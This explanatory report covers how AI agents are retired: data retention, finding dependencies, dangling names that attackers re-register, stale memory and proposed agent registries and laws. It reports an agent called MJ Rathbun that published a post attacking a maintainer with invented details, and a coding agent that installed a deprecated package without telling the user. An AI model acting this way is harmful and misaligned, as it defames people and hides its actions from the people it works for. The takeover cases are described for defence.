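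A company can satisfy most of both aims by deciding separately about each kind of data. Under UK Government Security's guidance on retiring systems, teams check whether data needs to be retained, moved or securely deleted. The company can delete most of the invoice agent's search results and working memory, which may include suppliers' bank details, on the day the agent retires. It should keep the approval records. These can refer to the original invoices, which the finance department keeps anyway, but they need their own copy of anything that may change. If a supplier updates its bank details in 2028, the record of a 2027 payment still has to show the old ones.

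Deciding which records to keep is harder for an agent that talks to customers, because nobody knows in advance which sentence of a conversation will matter. Keeping the full text for a short time and a record of each decision for longer is a reasonable compromise, but it will sometimes discard a sentence that a lawyer later asks about.

### Agents that last for minutes

These steps may seem unnecessary for short-lived agents. If an agent runs for ten minutes and its only credential expires after fifteen, there is no access left to revoke. And no one could take six careful steps for each of the 25,000 sub-agents that the invoice agent might start in a year.

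Relying on expiry instead of retiring each copy by hand works only if every credential expires. SC Media's *How to Govern AI Agents Using Non-Human Identity Principles* describes temporary agents that finish their tasks and leave credentials and permissions behind because nobody had recorded them for cleanup. It recommends recording each identity when it is created, since scans can miss such agents. A short-lived agent can also leave a message in a queue or a payment scheduled for next week.

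Short-lived agents are also harder to investigate. SC Media's *The hidden identity challenge of agentic AI* points out that investigators can't examine an agent that shut itself down before anyone noticed a problem. They depend on what the organization recorded while the agent was running, including who created it, its permissions, the systems it used and whether it started other agents.

Software should therefore handle the end of each run. It can let the token expire, check for unfinished work and add a closing entry to the log. The six steps then apply to the configuration that produces the copies and to any standing permissions.

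## Finding and cleaning up an agent's dependencies

The plan for retiring the invoice agent works only if the company knows whom to warn and what to cancel. Suppose the plan missed two uses of the agent. Every July, a script that helps prepare the company's tax return reads the agent's results table. Two suppliers' systems call a web address the agent runs to check whether the company has approved their invoices. Nobody in accounts payable knew about these uses, so nobody warned the tax department or the suppliers.

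### What the agent needs and what needs the agent

An agent depends on keys, tools, data stores, scheduled jobs and web addresses. People, reports and other agents depend on it. If the company overlooks a key the agent used, the access stays open, and nobody notices because nothing stops working. If the company overlooks a report that used the agent, a working system breaks or keeps running on old data. The company should therefore quickly remove anything only the agent needed and take longer over anything others still use.

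In this graph of the invoice agent, each arrow points from a user to something it needs:

```
payment report ----+
                   +--> results table --+
July tax script ---+                    |

+--> agent --+--> mailbox token

|            +--> finance account
supplier systems -----> status address -+            +--> model provider key

+--> employee's permission

+--> supplier key <-- other automation
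```

The right side is easier to list because someone had to issue each key or permission. The left side can grow without anyone's approval, since anyone who can read the table can build a report on it. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, other agents gradually come to rely on a procurement agent's outputs and trust whatever it does. A company could approve all of those agents and still not know that they rely on the procurement agent.

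### Declared dependencies

Software projects often come with a manifest, a file that lists the components they need. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shared repository in which each agent has a manifest listing its capabilities, permissions, connection details and dependencies. The repository would store every version under a fingerprint computed from its contents, so a user could check that nobody has altered it. A separate log would record when and why a version becomes active, deprecated, retired or revoked, and lookups would never return retired or revoked versions.

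A single manifest lists only what its own agent depends on. But if every agent in a repository has a manifest, searching them all for the invoice agent's name can find the agents that declared a need for it. Pautsch and colleagues cite left-pad, a trivial JavaScript package whose removal disrupted thousands of other projects. Searching the manifests before each removal would show which agents are about to lose a dependency.

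AgentHub is a prototype. Its first tests used eight agents and 24 requests, and measured only how well it matched people's requests to the right agent. Its designers still plan to measure how quickly a retirement reaches copies of the repository.

Manifests also omit dependencies an agent adds while working. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes coding agents that install servers offering tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The agents use a command that downloads and runs a package without adding it to the project's dependency file. Software inventories don't register the server as an application, so it is visible only on the developer's machine. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend limiting agents to an approved list of tools and versions, and logging each use. If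 something outside the agent enforces that list, undeclared tools can't run, so the list stays accurate.

### Logs and configuration databases

The invoice agent's own log shows which services it actually called. To find out who reads its results, the company has to check the access logs of the database and the status address. Many databases don't log reads unless an administrator turns this on, and even then the log may show only an account that several scripts share.

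The length of the audit period matters too. The 60-day audit that Guy Bourgault of Concentrix recommends will catch anything that runs at least every 60 days. If a process runs once a year on a date unrelated to the audit, the chance of catching it is 60 ÷ 365, or about 16%. An audit on March 1 would go back only to the end of December and miss the July tax script. Keeping full logs for a year can be expensive, but the company needs only one line for each account that reads the table, with the date it last did so. Thirteen months of those records would take up almost no space.

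A configuration management database records a company's systems and the connections between them. Bourgault told IT Brew that companies can find an agent's connections by repurposing the tools that use these databases. This method can find a connection used only once a year, because an entry doesn't depend on recent activity. It misses any connection that nobody entered, which probably includes those made by a script that someone in the tax department wrote one afternoon.

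Such a database is also a good place to record permissions that sit outside the agent's own platform. In an example from IT Brew, an agent with an identity in Microsoft's Entra can also use Google Cloud because a setting at Google allows access with Entra's tokens. If the company deletes the identity but forgets the setting, it leaves a dangling reference, meaning a name, address or permission that still points to something the company has removed. Will Pocknell of Insight advises removing the setting so that nobody accidentally gains extra privileges through it.

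### Trial shutdowns

In a trial shutdown, the company disables the agent but keeps it recoverable, then waits to see who complains. The method's main strength is that it can reveal users who appear on no list. The two suppliers, for instance, would probably call when their systems stopped getting answers.

But a two-week trial has only about a 4% chance (14 ÷ 365) of including the day a yearly process runs. It can also miss a user that reads the agent's output without ever contacting the agent. An opinion piece in Help Net Security describes a hypothetical agent that keeps a customer record current and a renewal system that reads the record every Monday. After someone deletes the agent, the renewal system sends a quote based on weeks-old information.

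The invoice agent's payment report has the same weakness. If the company stops the agent but leaves the table in place, the report will still come out on Monday with last week's invoices, and the company might pay them again.

This kind of failure has happened in ordinary software. In October 2011 the US stockbroker Knight Capital tested its disaster recovery system over a weekend with made-up data. One trading desk's system was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident and notes that Knight had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

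The company can find silent readers by blocking the table as well as stopping the agent. A report that can't read the table produces an error, and the error message can name someone to contact. The July script will still fail, but the tax department will know at once and can ask for an archived copy. Leaving the old table readable would have caused less disruption in April, but the July tax return would have been missing everything since the agent stopped.

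Here is what each method would find for the invoice agent, including a tool that it installed for itself:

| Dependency | Manifest | 60 days of logs | Configuration database | Two-week shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider key | Yes, if declared | Yes | If someone entered it | No |
| Tool the agent installed | No | If the company logs tool use | Unlikely | No |
| Monday payment report | No | If the database logs reads | If someone entered it | If the company blocks the table or someone spots old figures |
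| Suppliers' status checks | No | Yes | Unlikely | Yes, if a supplier complains |
| July tax script | No | No | If someone entered it | No |

The company should use several methods, including asking the departments that handle yearly work. Asking the tax department would be more likely to find the July script than all the other methods combined.

### A safe order of removal

The graph gives a simple rule: remove something only when nothing still in use has an arrow pointing to it.

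The payment report, the tax script and the suppliers' systems all depend on the agent, so the company first moves them to the new finance system. It then finishes the invoices already in the agent's queue. Once nothing depends on the agent, the company can stop it and then cancel its credentials, except for the supplier key. The other automation still uses that key, so the company has to keep it active until that automation's team installs its own.

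Working from right to left would leave invoices half processed, which the company accepts only in an emergency. Even then, the graph shows whom to call about the interruption.

The rule fails if the arrows form a circle. Suppose the other automation uses the invoice agent's table to update supplier records, and the agent reads those records to match invoices. Each needs the other, so neither can go first. The company can break the circle by giving the automation a fixed copy of the table for a few days, or by moving both to the new system on the same evening.

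The company deals with names last. An email address, a web address or an agent's name can appear in a supplier's settings, an old manual or another agent's instructions, and none of these will be on the company's graph, so it can never be sure that nothing still uses a name. If the company gives up the status address and a stranger takes it over, the stranger could send the two suppliers any answer. The safest choice is usually to keep the name and have it return a message saying that the agent has retired and what to use instead.

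### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight's larger loss came ten months after the test-data mistake. It involved ordinary trading software, not AI, but it is the best-documented example of the damage that leftover code and a reused name can cause.

According to the SEC's order, Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old function in it, called Power Peg, kept sending small orders until it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted filled shares and did not retest Power Peg, which would now have kept sending orders after the customer's order was filled.

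In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check.

When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag started Power Peg. It made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with billions of dollars' worth of unwanted stock positions and lost more than $460 million on them, according to the SEC. Some accounts put the loss at $440 million.

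From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails could have warned Knight, but it hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Then, while trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Those servers still had Power Peg, so the flag now started it there too.

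The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying most of the findings. According to the order, a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. A new flag would probably have prevented it too, because no old function on the eighth server would have matched it. Knight's attempted repair also shows why people need to know what will take over when they remove something.

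Agents have an advantage over Knight's eighth server, which was still connected to the market, because a company can cancel an agent's credentials. Suppose the company stops the invoice agent on seven servers but misses the eighth, and the new finance system then reuses the name of the old job queue. The leftover copy would start taking jobs, but it couldn't approve anything if the company had canceled its credentials.

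### Abandoned storage names

Amazon's S3 service keeps files in "buckets", and each bucket's name is part of its web address. When an owner deletes a bucket, someone else can register the name. In another case that isn't about AI, the security company watchTowr studied what happens next and published the results in February 2025.

watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later* describes how its researchers searched for references to deleted buckets that governments, large companies and open-source projects had once used. They registered about 150 of the names and logged every request. The whole exercise cost a little over $400, or roughly $3 a name. In two months the buckets received more than 8 million requests, about three every two seconds, including some from government and military networks. The requests were for software updates, programs, website code and server settings. An attacker could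 have answered them with malicious versions.

Some of the names had been out of use for years. An open-source project removed one bucket from its documentation in March 2015, but computers were still requesting programs from it more than nine years later. The social app Houseparty closed in 2021, yet requests for its files came from almost 3,000 internet addresses. A 2012 security notice on a US government website still linked to a patch in an abandoned bucket.

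The 8 million figure isn't a count of potential victims, because one program can send the same request thousands of times, and some programs check a file's digital signature and would have rejected a fake. watchTowr also sells products that look for this kind of weakness, and it chose names likely to get attention. But the study is strong evidence that requests can continue long after an owner has forgotten a name, and that keeping a name costs very little. Amazon later blocked anyone else from registering most of the buckets.

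### Abandoned tools and reused names

Agents face the same problem with the tool servers they call. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six public registries in mid-2025. Four of the registries mostly link to code on GitHub, and 1,379 of their links were dead. For 212 of them, the owner's GitHub account no longer existed, so anyone could register the account name and publish a new server at the old address. The registry would then list an attacker's server as the original.

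Another 304 links still worked but were also open to takeover. When an owner renames a GitHub account, the old address redirects to the new one, and the old name becomes available. If someone takes that name and recreates the repository, the old address leads to their code instead. Together, the 516 cases were about 1% of the listings in the four registries. Li and Gao did not carry out any takeovers.

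GitHub frees the name of a deleted account after 90 days, so a company that checks its agents' tool addresses every month would have at least two chances to notice the deletion before someone else could take the name. Monthly checks don't work for renamed accounts, because their old names are free at once. A company can protect itself in both cases by keeping its own copy of the tool's code.

The links can also fail quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of tool servers reachable over the internet, found that 193 of 464 servers were unreachable about three days later. Many were probably temporary installations on shared hosting, so the rate may be much lower for servers that companies depend on.

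An abandoned tool that still works can be a bigger risk than one that is no longer available. Help Net Security reported that agents were installing tool servers whose maintainers had archived them in May 2025. The servers have four serious flaws that the maintainers won't fix, one of which can let an attacker run any command on the developer's machine. The security company Glow studied only sessions that involved an outdated server, so its data doesn't show how often agents make this mistake. In 98% of those sessions, the agent seems to have taken the package name from its model's training data. In one session, the agent looked up the package, got a notice that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and never told the user.

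The outdated packages had more than 17.3 million downloads after July 2025. npm, the site that distributes them, lets an owner remove a package only if it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, has one owner and has no other public packages that depend on it. The rule guards against another left-pad incident, but it also keeps popular packages with known flaws available. Their owners can only add a deprecation notice, which agents can ignore.

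Names written for agents to read can dangle too. Some websites publish a file called llms.txt to help AI systems use the site. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported on researchers who checked 6,214 websites of large companies and defense contractors. On 120 of them, about 2%, these files named software packages or web addresses that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of the names and published harmless packages under them that reported back when installed. A report came from a Fortune 500 company's systems within an hour, and a few dozen more followed.

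Published takeovers involve the things agents use, and there seems to be no public case of someone taking over a retired agent's own name. The closest evidence is about AI models. In September 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker can re-register a deleted account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and publish a different model under the old name. Systems that fetch the model by name then get the attacker's version. SecurityWeek reported that Google's Vertex AI still listed a model as verified after its author's account no longer existed. The researchers registered the account's name, and when Vertex AI ran their model, they gained access to the system hosting it.

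Skills, which are packages of instructions that agents load for particular tasks, have the same weakness. *Context Matters* (2026) found 121 skills in two public directories that pointed to just seven repositories open to takeover. GitHub permanently retires a repository's name only if the repository had enough downloads, so little-used tools are the least protected. Deleting a skill from a directory may not remove every copy. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an attack in which hosting sites removed the harmful skills within twelve hours, but copies remained in other directories and on users' machines.

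A company can avoid reusing its own agents' names by keeping retired entries in the registry. It should also have other systems refer to agents by a permanent ID. Otherwise, if a new agent were given a retired agent's name, such as "invoice agent", any system that still trusted that name would trust the new agent.

### Leftover memory

An agent's name can also stay in other agents' memory after the agent is retired. Li and Gao tested a small version of this problem in four programs that connect AI models to tools, including Cursor and Claude Desktop. They removed a tool server, then reopened an earlier conversation in which the model had used the tool. Although the tool was no longer on the current list, some models found it in the conversation history and requested it again. None of the four programs checked whether the tool still existed before trying to call it.

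The call failed, so the immediate harm was small. But the program then sends the error back to the model, which may choose the wrong tool. In a separate test, when two tools had the same name, Cursor always called the one listed first. If a new server offered a tool with the removed tool's name, a model continuing an old conversation could presumably call the new tool.

There is little public evidence on what happens when a whole agent is retired but other agents still have information from it in memory. Suppose the invoice agent had saved a note in a memory store it shared with a purchasing agent, stating that a supplier's bank details were correct. The purchasing agent could keep relying on the note after the invoice agent was retired, even if the supplier's details had since changed. Credential checks would not catch this, because the purchasing agent is allowed to read the shared store.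 When the company cancels the retired agent's keys, it should also find the agent's entries in shared stores and delete them or mark them with the date and the agent's name.

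## Registers that span organizations and registration by law

A company can look up its own agents, but outsiders who deal with those agents usually can't. Suppose a supplier gets an email, apparently from the invoice agent, asking it to confirm its bank details. The company's registry contains the agent's purpose and its sponsor's name, but the supplier can't read it. The company has good reason to keep the registry closed, since attackers could use it too. The supplier also doesn't know whether the email came from the company's agent or from a thief using its name. It can phone the company and ask, but that isn't possible for someone who meets an agent with no known operator.

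### The agent called MJ Rathbun

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, which gets about 130 million downloads a month, closed a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun. The account belonged to an AI agent, and the project requires a person who understands any new code. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then researched him and published a post that accused him of prejudice and of fearing competition, and that presented invented details as fact.

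Shambaugh knew he was dealing with an agent but couldn't find out who ran it. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an assistant that people can use to set up agents without registering. No AI company operated the agent, so none could simply switch it off.

Shambaugh later reconstructed the agent's activity from GitHub's records, in a post that the AI Incident Database (2026) reprints. The agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. Days later it was still active and nobody had claimed it, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of online commenters took the agent's side.

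The operator then came forward anonymously and called the agent a social experiment. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator had mostly sent it short messages, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denied having ordered or read the post. After the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally and left it running. It ran for six days after the attack. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent did.

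Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) still describes the operator and the model as unidentified.

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account, so that a public record would remain. Keeping a retired agent's registry entry serves the same purpose.

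Even if the operator had kept a perfect private record of the agent, it would not have helped Shambaugh. He needed a way to reach someone able and willing to stop the agent. The operator already knew about the complaint and kept the agent running, so having the operator's name might not have been enough.

Before the operator appeared, Shambaugh had asked anyone claiming the agent to send him a unique key and post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that the person controlled the account without revealing who they were. Most of the proposed public directories rely on some version of this test.

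### What the proposed directories check

The simplest proposal needs no directory. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced, whoever runs an agent publishes its card at a standard address on their own website. The secure connection proves who controls the site, but the claims on the card are the publisher's own, as *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* points out. The publisher withdraws the agent by deleting the card. Programs that saved a copy find out only when they fetch the card again, and the card has no field for how long a copy stays valid.

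The MCP Registry lists tool servers, not agents, but it shows how a shared directory handles removal. It opened as a preview in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and was still in preview in March 2026, according to its documentation. Publishers have to prove that they control the name they publish under, through a GitHub account or a web domain, according to the MCP Registry. If the maintainers remove a server, its status changes to "deleted", but its description usually stays readable. Operators of other directories that copy the list decide whether to drop the server. Under the MCP Registry's *Moderation Policy*, maintainers don't remove servers for security vulnerabilities, so an abandoned server with known flaws can stay listed.

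*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) describes an index called NANDA, meant to help agents from different organizations find and check one another. The index stores only a small signed record for each agent, with an expiry time and the address of a fuller description kept elsewhere. Individuals can register agents directly. A company or government can instead have the index point to its own registry, to keep control over what outsiders see.

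The fuller description carries signatures from issuers, such as companies or certification bodies, and each reader decides which issuers to trust. An issuer withdraws a claim by marking it as revoked on a published status list. Raskar and colleagues aim for revocation in less than a second, but that helps only readers who check the list. In their example, a program may save the index record for an hour, so one that saved it a minute before the revocation and skipped the check could keep calling the agent for another 59 minutes.

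*Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) describes a website where people can browse agents and sign in with a Google account. Anyone can open one in a few minutes, so the sign-in shows that the same person is managing the entry but gives an outsider little idea of who that person is.

The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties each agent to an internet domain name. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) proposed it as a universal directory, and *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Narajala, Courtney and Sheriff, 2026) gives a more concrete design. A registration authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, by the same automated method that many websites use to get security certificates. It then issues one certificate for the server and another for a specific version of the agent, and records each event in the agent's lifecycle in a log to which entries can only be added.

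The second certificate addresses a problem that *ANS v2* (2026) describes, where the server and its certificate are still valid but "the code behind it is no longer what was audited". It also provides one way to decide what counts as one agent, since a new version keeps the domain but gets a new name and certificate.

GoDaddy, which sells domain names, runs a public registry built on ANS. GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation* includes a command to revoke an agent's certificate, and the log keeps the agent's history afterward. GoDaddy calls ANS an open standard, but the April version was only a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. That draft was due to expire on October 15, 2026.

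Domain names have the same weakness as the abandoned storage names that watchTowr bought. If the company lets its domain lapse, a stranger could buy it and register a new agent there. The log would record the change, but someone would have to check the log to notice.

### A draft in which only the agent can retire itself

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes permanent identifiers, partly because domain names expire and can pass to someone else. It is one person's draft at the IETF and has no formal standing there. The latest revision is dated October 27, 2026.

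A single registry would hold one record per agent, and competing registrars would enroll the agents, much as companies compete to sell domain names. Agents can enroll at five levels of assurance. The top two require a security chip or hardware token that its manufacturer has certified. Each device can back only one identity, so a thousand identities at those levels would normally require a thousand devices. The lowest level requires only a software key.

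To decommission an agent, someone sends a request signed with one of its active keys. The registry then permanently disables all of the agent's keys and marks the record as decommissioned. It never deletes the record or reassigns its identifier to another agent. This closely resembles the "retired" state suited to a company's own registry.

In a company, a sponsor or administrator can stop an agent from outside, but in Drake's design only the agent, or whoever controls one of its keys, can decommission it. The draft deliberately withholds this power from the registrars, the registry's operator and the governing body. The governing body can revoke a registrar's accreditation, but that affects every agent the registrar serves.

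A reasonable argument for this rule is that a global registry that could switch off any agent would attract governments, litigants and hackers, and a single mistake could shut down an agent that many people rely on. Drake instead lets the services an agent uses decide whether to refuse it. But for an agent like MJ Rathbun, the rule would leave decommissioning to the one person who had chosen to keep it running.

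The rule also causes trouble for well-meaning operators. If the agent's only device breaks, nobody can sign the request, so its record can never change to "decommissioned". A thief who controls the device could sign the request and permanently retire a healthy agent. An agent can guard against this by turning on an optional hold, which requires its registrar to release certain changes before they take effect. A company using the system would need a spare key for every agent, kept somewhere the agent can't reach.

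Drake keeps the operator's details out of the public record, though a registrar may collect them, so an outsider would learn little there about whom to contact. If MJ Rathbun had enrolled, Shambaugh could have confirmed that two posts came from the same agent, but to find out who ran it he would have had to ask the registrar.

Drake operates a beta registrar that enrolls agents at all five levels. The proposal's reference registry only creates and checks agent records, so its decommissioning procedure does not work yet.

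| Proposal | Who can register | What they prove | How an entry ends | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cards | Anyone with a website | Control of the website | The publisher deletes the card | In use |
| MCP Registry (tools only) | Anyone with a GitHub account or domain | Control of the account or domain | Marked "deleted", usually still readable | In use as a preview |
| NANDA index | Individuals, companies and governments | Claims signed by issuers the reader trusts | The issuer revokes the claim | An early working index |
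| Agent Name Service | Anyone with a domain | Control of the domain | Certificate revoked, log kept | GoDaddy runs a registry |
| Drake's draft | Anyone with a suitable device or software key | Control of the device or key | The agent signs a request, record kept | Beta, without decommissioning |

All five are voluntary, and an outsider would have to guess which one to search. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* calls the lack of connection between such systems the critical gap. Even if they were connected, they would still leave out any agent whose operator chose not to register it.

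### The case for requiring registration

Much of the case for public identifiers comes from Alan Chan and colleagues. Their *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) describes an investigator who doesn't know whom to investigate after an incident, and people who don't know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. Shambaugh had both problems two years later. The paper proposes giving each running instance of an AI system an ID, along with information that people dealing with it can look up. It argues that IDs are most warranted where a system could have large effects, for example by making payments or contacting real people. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues combine identifiers with activity logs and real-time monitoring.

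In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh ask what institutions markets would need if agents did much of the trading. People and companies have legal identities, and a company generally has to register before it can trade under its own name, so a customer it cheats can find out whom to sue. An agent has no such identity unless someone creates one, which is the economic reason for considering registration.

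These arguments establish that outsiders need to trace an agent to someone responsible. To justify a legal duty to register, one would also have to show that operators are unwilling to identify their agents voluntarily, that the register would include the agents that cause trouble, and that someone could act on an entry.

The MJ Rathbun case supports the first of these conditions, because the operator stayed hidden until the story had spread widely. It counts against the others, because an operator who wants to stay anonymous has little reason to register, and this one didn't stop the agent after learning of the harm. To work, a register would have needed either a penalty that the operator feared or a service willing to refuse the agent. This is only one case, however, and careless operators differ from malicious ones. Some careless people would register if their software did it for them.

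### Privacy

A register that ties every agent to a person could expose what people use agents for, such as medical questions or political writing. It would also be a valuable target for thieves. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the privacy risk and the risk of concentrating power in whoever runs the system.

The register does not have to publish names. Anyone can see a car's license plate, but only certain people can look up its owner. Drake separates the public record from the registrar's contact details, which would allow the same for agents. NANDA has an optional route that hides the identity of whoever is looking up an agent, which adds 30 to 60 milliseconds per lookup.

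Shambaugh's behavior suggests that sealed records could meet most outsiders' needs. He found clues to the operator's location but didn't publish them, because he thought a witch hunt would not be productive. He wanted to know how the agent had been set up, and he wanted it stopped. A registrar could have forwarded both requests without naming the operator. Privacy is therefore a strong objection to a public list of operators but a much weaker one to a sealed list, as long as the law limits who can open it.

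### Cost to small and open-source developers

Shambaugh estimated that OpenClaw's software had reached hundreds of thousands of personal computers. If 300,000 people each spent 20 minutes registering one agent, they would spend 100,000 hours. That is a modest burden on each person, but at that rate someone who starts twenty agents a week would spend almost seven hours a week registering them. Many people would ignore a registration rule.

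The duty to register an agent also has to fall on someone who can carry it out. For an open-source agent program, that is the operator, because the volunteers who publish the program don't know who installs it or what for. Registering each operator once, and letting software issue IDs to that operator's agents, would remove most of the repeated work. Requiring a separate form for every agent would mainly burden hobbyists and small firms, since a large company would hardly notice the extra work.

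### Agents run from abroad

An agent can run in a country that has no such law and act on websites everywhere. Legislators can extend their rules to foreign companies, as the EU did with the AI Act, which covers providers that place AI systems on the EU market regardless of where the providers are established (see the scope provision in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This works on companies with customers or property in Europe but does little against an anonymous person with a rented server.

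Governments can more easily reach the services an agent needs, such as websites, payment companies and model providers. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues suggest that providers of computing power and tools could require identification before giving access. MJ Rathbun's operator presumably had accounts with several model providers. If every request had carried the same agent ID, an investigator could have connected the requests across providers.

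### The ease of not registering

The hardest objection is that an unregistered agent can act as an ordinary user. A company can deny access to unregistered agents because it controls its systems and issues the credentials, but a public website gives accounts to strangers, so an agent can sign up without revealing that it is an agent.

To refuse unregistered agents, the website would first have to tell agents from people. Suppose a site has 1,000,000 human users and 10,000 undeclared agents, and its detection software is right 95% of the time for both groups. It would flag 9,500 agents and 50,000 people, so about 84% of the flagged accounts would be human. The site could ask everyone it flagged to prove their identity, but then 50,000 people would lose some privacy because of a rule meant to identify agents.

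Registration is more practical where a service already knows its customers. A bank can refuse any automated payment request that lacks an agent's ID, without having to guess whether a human sent it. An agent could still use its owner's login, but then the bank knows which customer to hold responsible. The case for compulsory registration is therefore strongest for agents that move money or make contracts. For anonymous posting, it is more promising to give people a quick way to report an agent to the site where it acts and to require the site to respond. Shambaugh called for obligations on platforms, along with rules on identification, liability and tracing ownership.

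### The EU database

The EU's AI Act creates the most developed public register, but the register has no category for agents. Article 49 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to register itself and the system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. The requirement covers systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and judging creditworthiness. Public authorities must also register their use of these systems. Some entries, including those on policing and migration, go in a section the public can't see.

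An agent has to be in the database only if its purpose is on the list. An agent that decides on consumers' loan applications would normally need an entry. The invoice agent would not, and neither would an agent that submits code to open-source projects. Each entry describes a system, not each running copy, so an outsider can't use it to tell which copy sent a message.

Amendments adopted in 2026 changed the timing and some of the content. Obligations on stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Parliament approved the text, which corresponds to the final law, on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

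A provider can conclude that a system on the list isn't high-risk, for instance because it does only a narrow preparatory task. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement for such systems, but Parliament and the Council restored it with simpler content, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider could easily describe an agent as only preparing decisions for a person, and registration gives outsiders an entry to challenge if the agent turns out to do more.

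Providers have to keep their database entries up to date, including whether the system is on the market, withdrawn or recalled. The Act separately requires a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that doesn't comply with it. Neither duty covers decommissioning an ordinary agent that nobody needs anymore. A company that stopped offering its loan agent would update the entry, but the entry wouldn't show whether the agent's old keys still worked.

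### China's filings and its plan for agents

China already requires some AI services to file with the government. Under its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people must file within ten working days of starting the service. They must report changes within ten working days and cancel the filing within 20 working days of ending the service. The 2023 rules on generative AI apply the filing system to services offered to the public that have the same kind of influence. These filings cover an agent only if it is part of such a service, but the cancellation deadline is unusually clear for a government register.

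On May 8, 2026, three Chinese authorities issued a policy document on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) describes it as the first time China has systematically treated agents as something to govern in their own right. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, the authorities plan a national registration platform that would give agents digital IDs to make their actions traceable. High-risk sectors such as healthcare would face filing requirements and product recalls, while low-risk sectors would regulate themselves.

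City News Service calls the May document a set of rules, but Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls it implementation guidelines. The Chinese title uses a word usually translated as "opinions", which normally means policy for government departments to carry out, not a regulation that binds companies directly. The platform is therefore best understood as a plan, and the document as creating no general duty to register agents. More specific duties may follow. Zhao (2026), in *China's new AI rules*, counts agents among the subjects of three regulatory developments in July and sees a shift from broad principles to more operational rules.

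A recall removes a faulty product from use, but when an owner retires a working agent they no longer need, someone would still have to cancel its ID. The 20-day rule from algorithm filings would cover both cases if the platform carries it over.

### Singapore and the United States

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, covers AI agents specifically, but it is voluntary guidance for the organizations that deploy them. It creates no government register, so there is no public entry to withdraw. HKU's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) contrasts this bottom-up approach with China's top-down one, which sets priorities for 19 uses of agents. Singapore's approach costs small developers less, but outsiders still have to rely on each organization to answer for its own agents.

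The United States government keeps inventories of how it uses AI. A 2020 executive order told federal agencies to create them, and an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires agencies to update and publish them every year, with exceptions such as national security systems. The inventories list uses rather than individual agents, so one entry could cover many agents or none. Agencies can report a use as retired, which leaves a record of it. The inventories don't cover private companies or individuals.

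| Register or framework | Does it cover agents as such? | Does it provide for removal? |
|---|---|---|
| EU database for high-risk systems | No, it covers systems by their use | Providers update the status when they withdraw or recall a system |
| China's algorithm filings | No, they cover certain public services | Providers cancel the filing within 20 working days of ending the service |
| China's planned agent platform | Yes | Recalls in high-risk sectors, with no published procedure for retiring an ID |
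| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Yes, as voluntary guidance | It has no register |
| US federal AI inventories | No, they cover agencies' uses of AI | Agencies can report a use as retired |

A private company that runs the invoice agent would not have to enter it in any of these registers, so a supplier who gets a strange email from the agent still depends on what the company chooses to publish. A page on the company's website could give the agent's email address, what it is allowed to ask for, whether it is still in service and a contact who can stop it. The page need not list the agent's permissions or its sponsor's name. It should stay up after the agent retires, for the same reason the company keeps the agent's old web address.

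## What these controls do against a rogue agent

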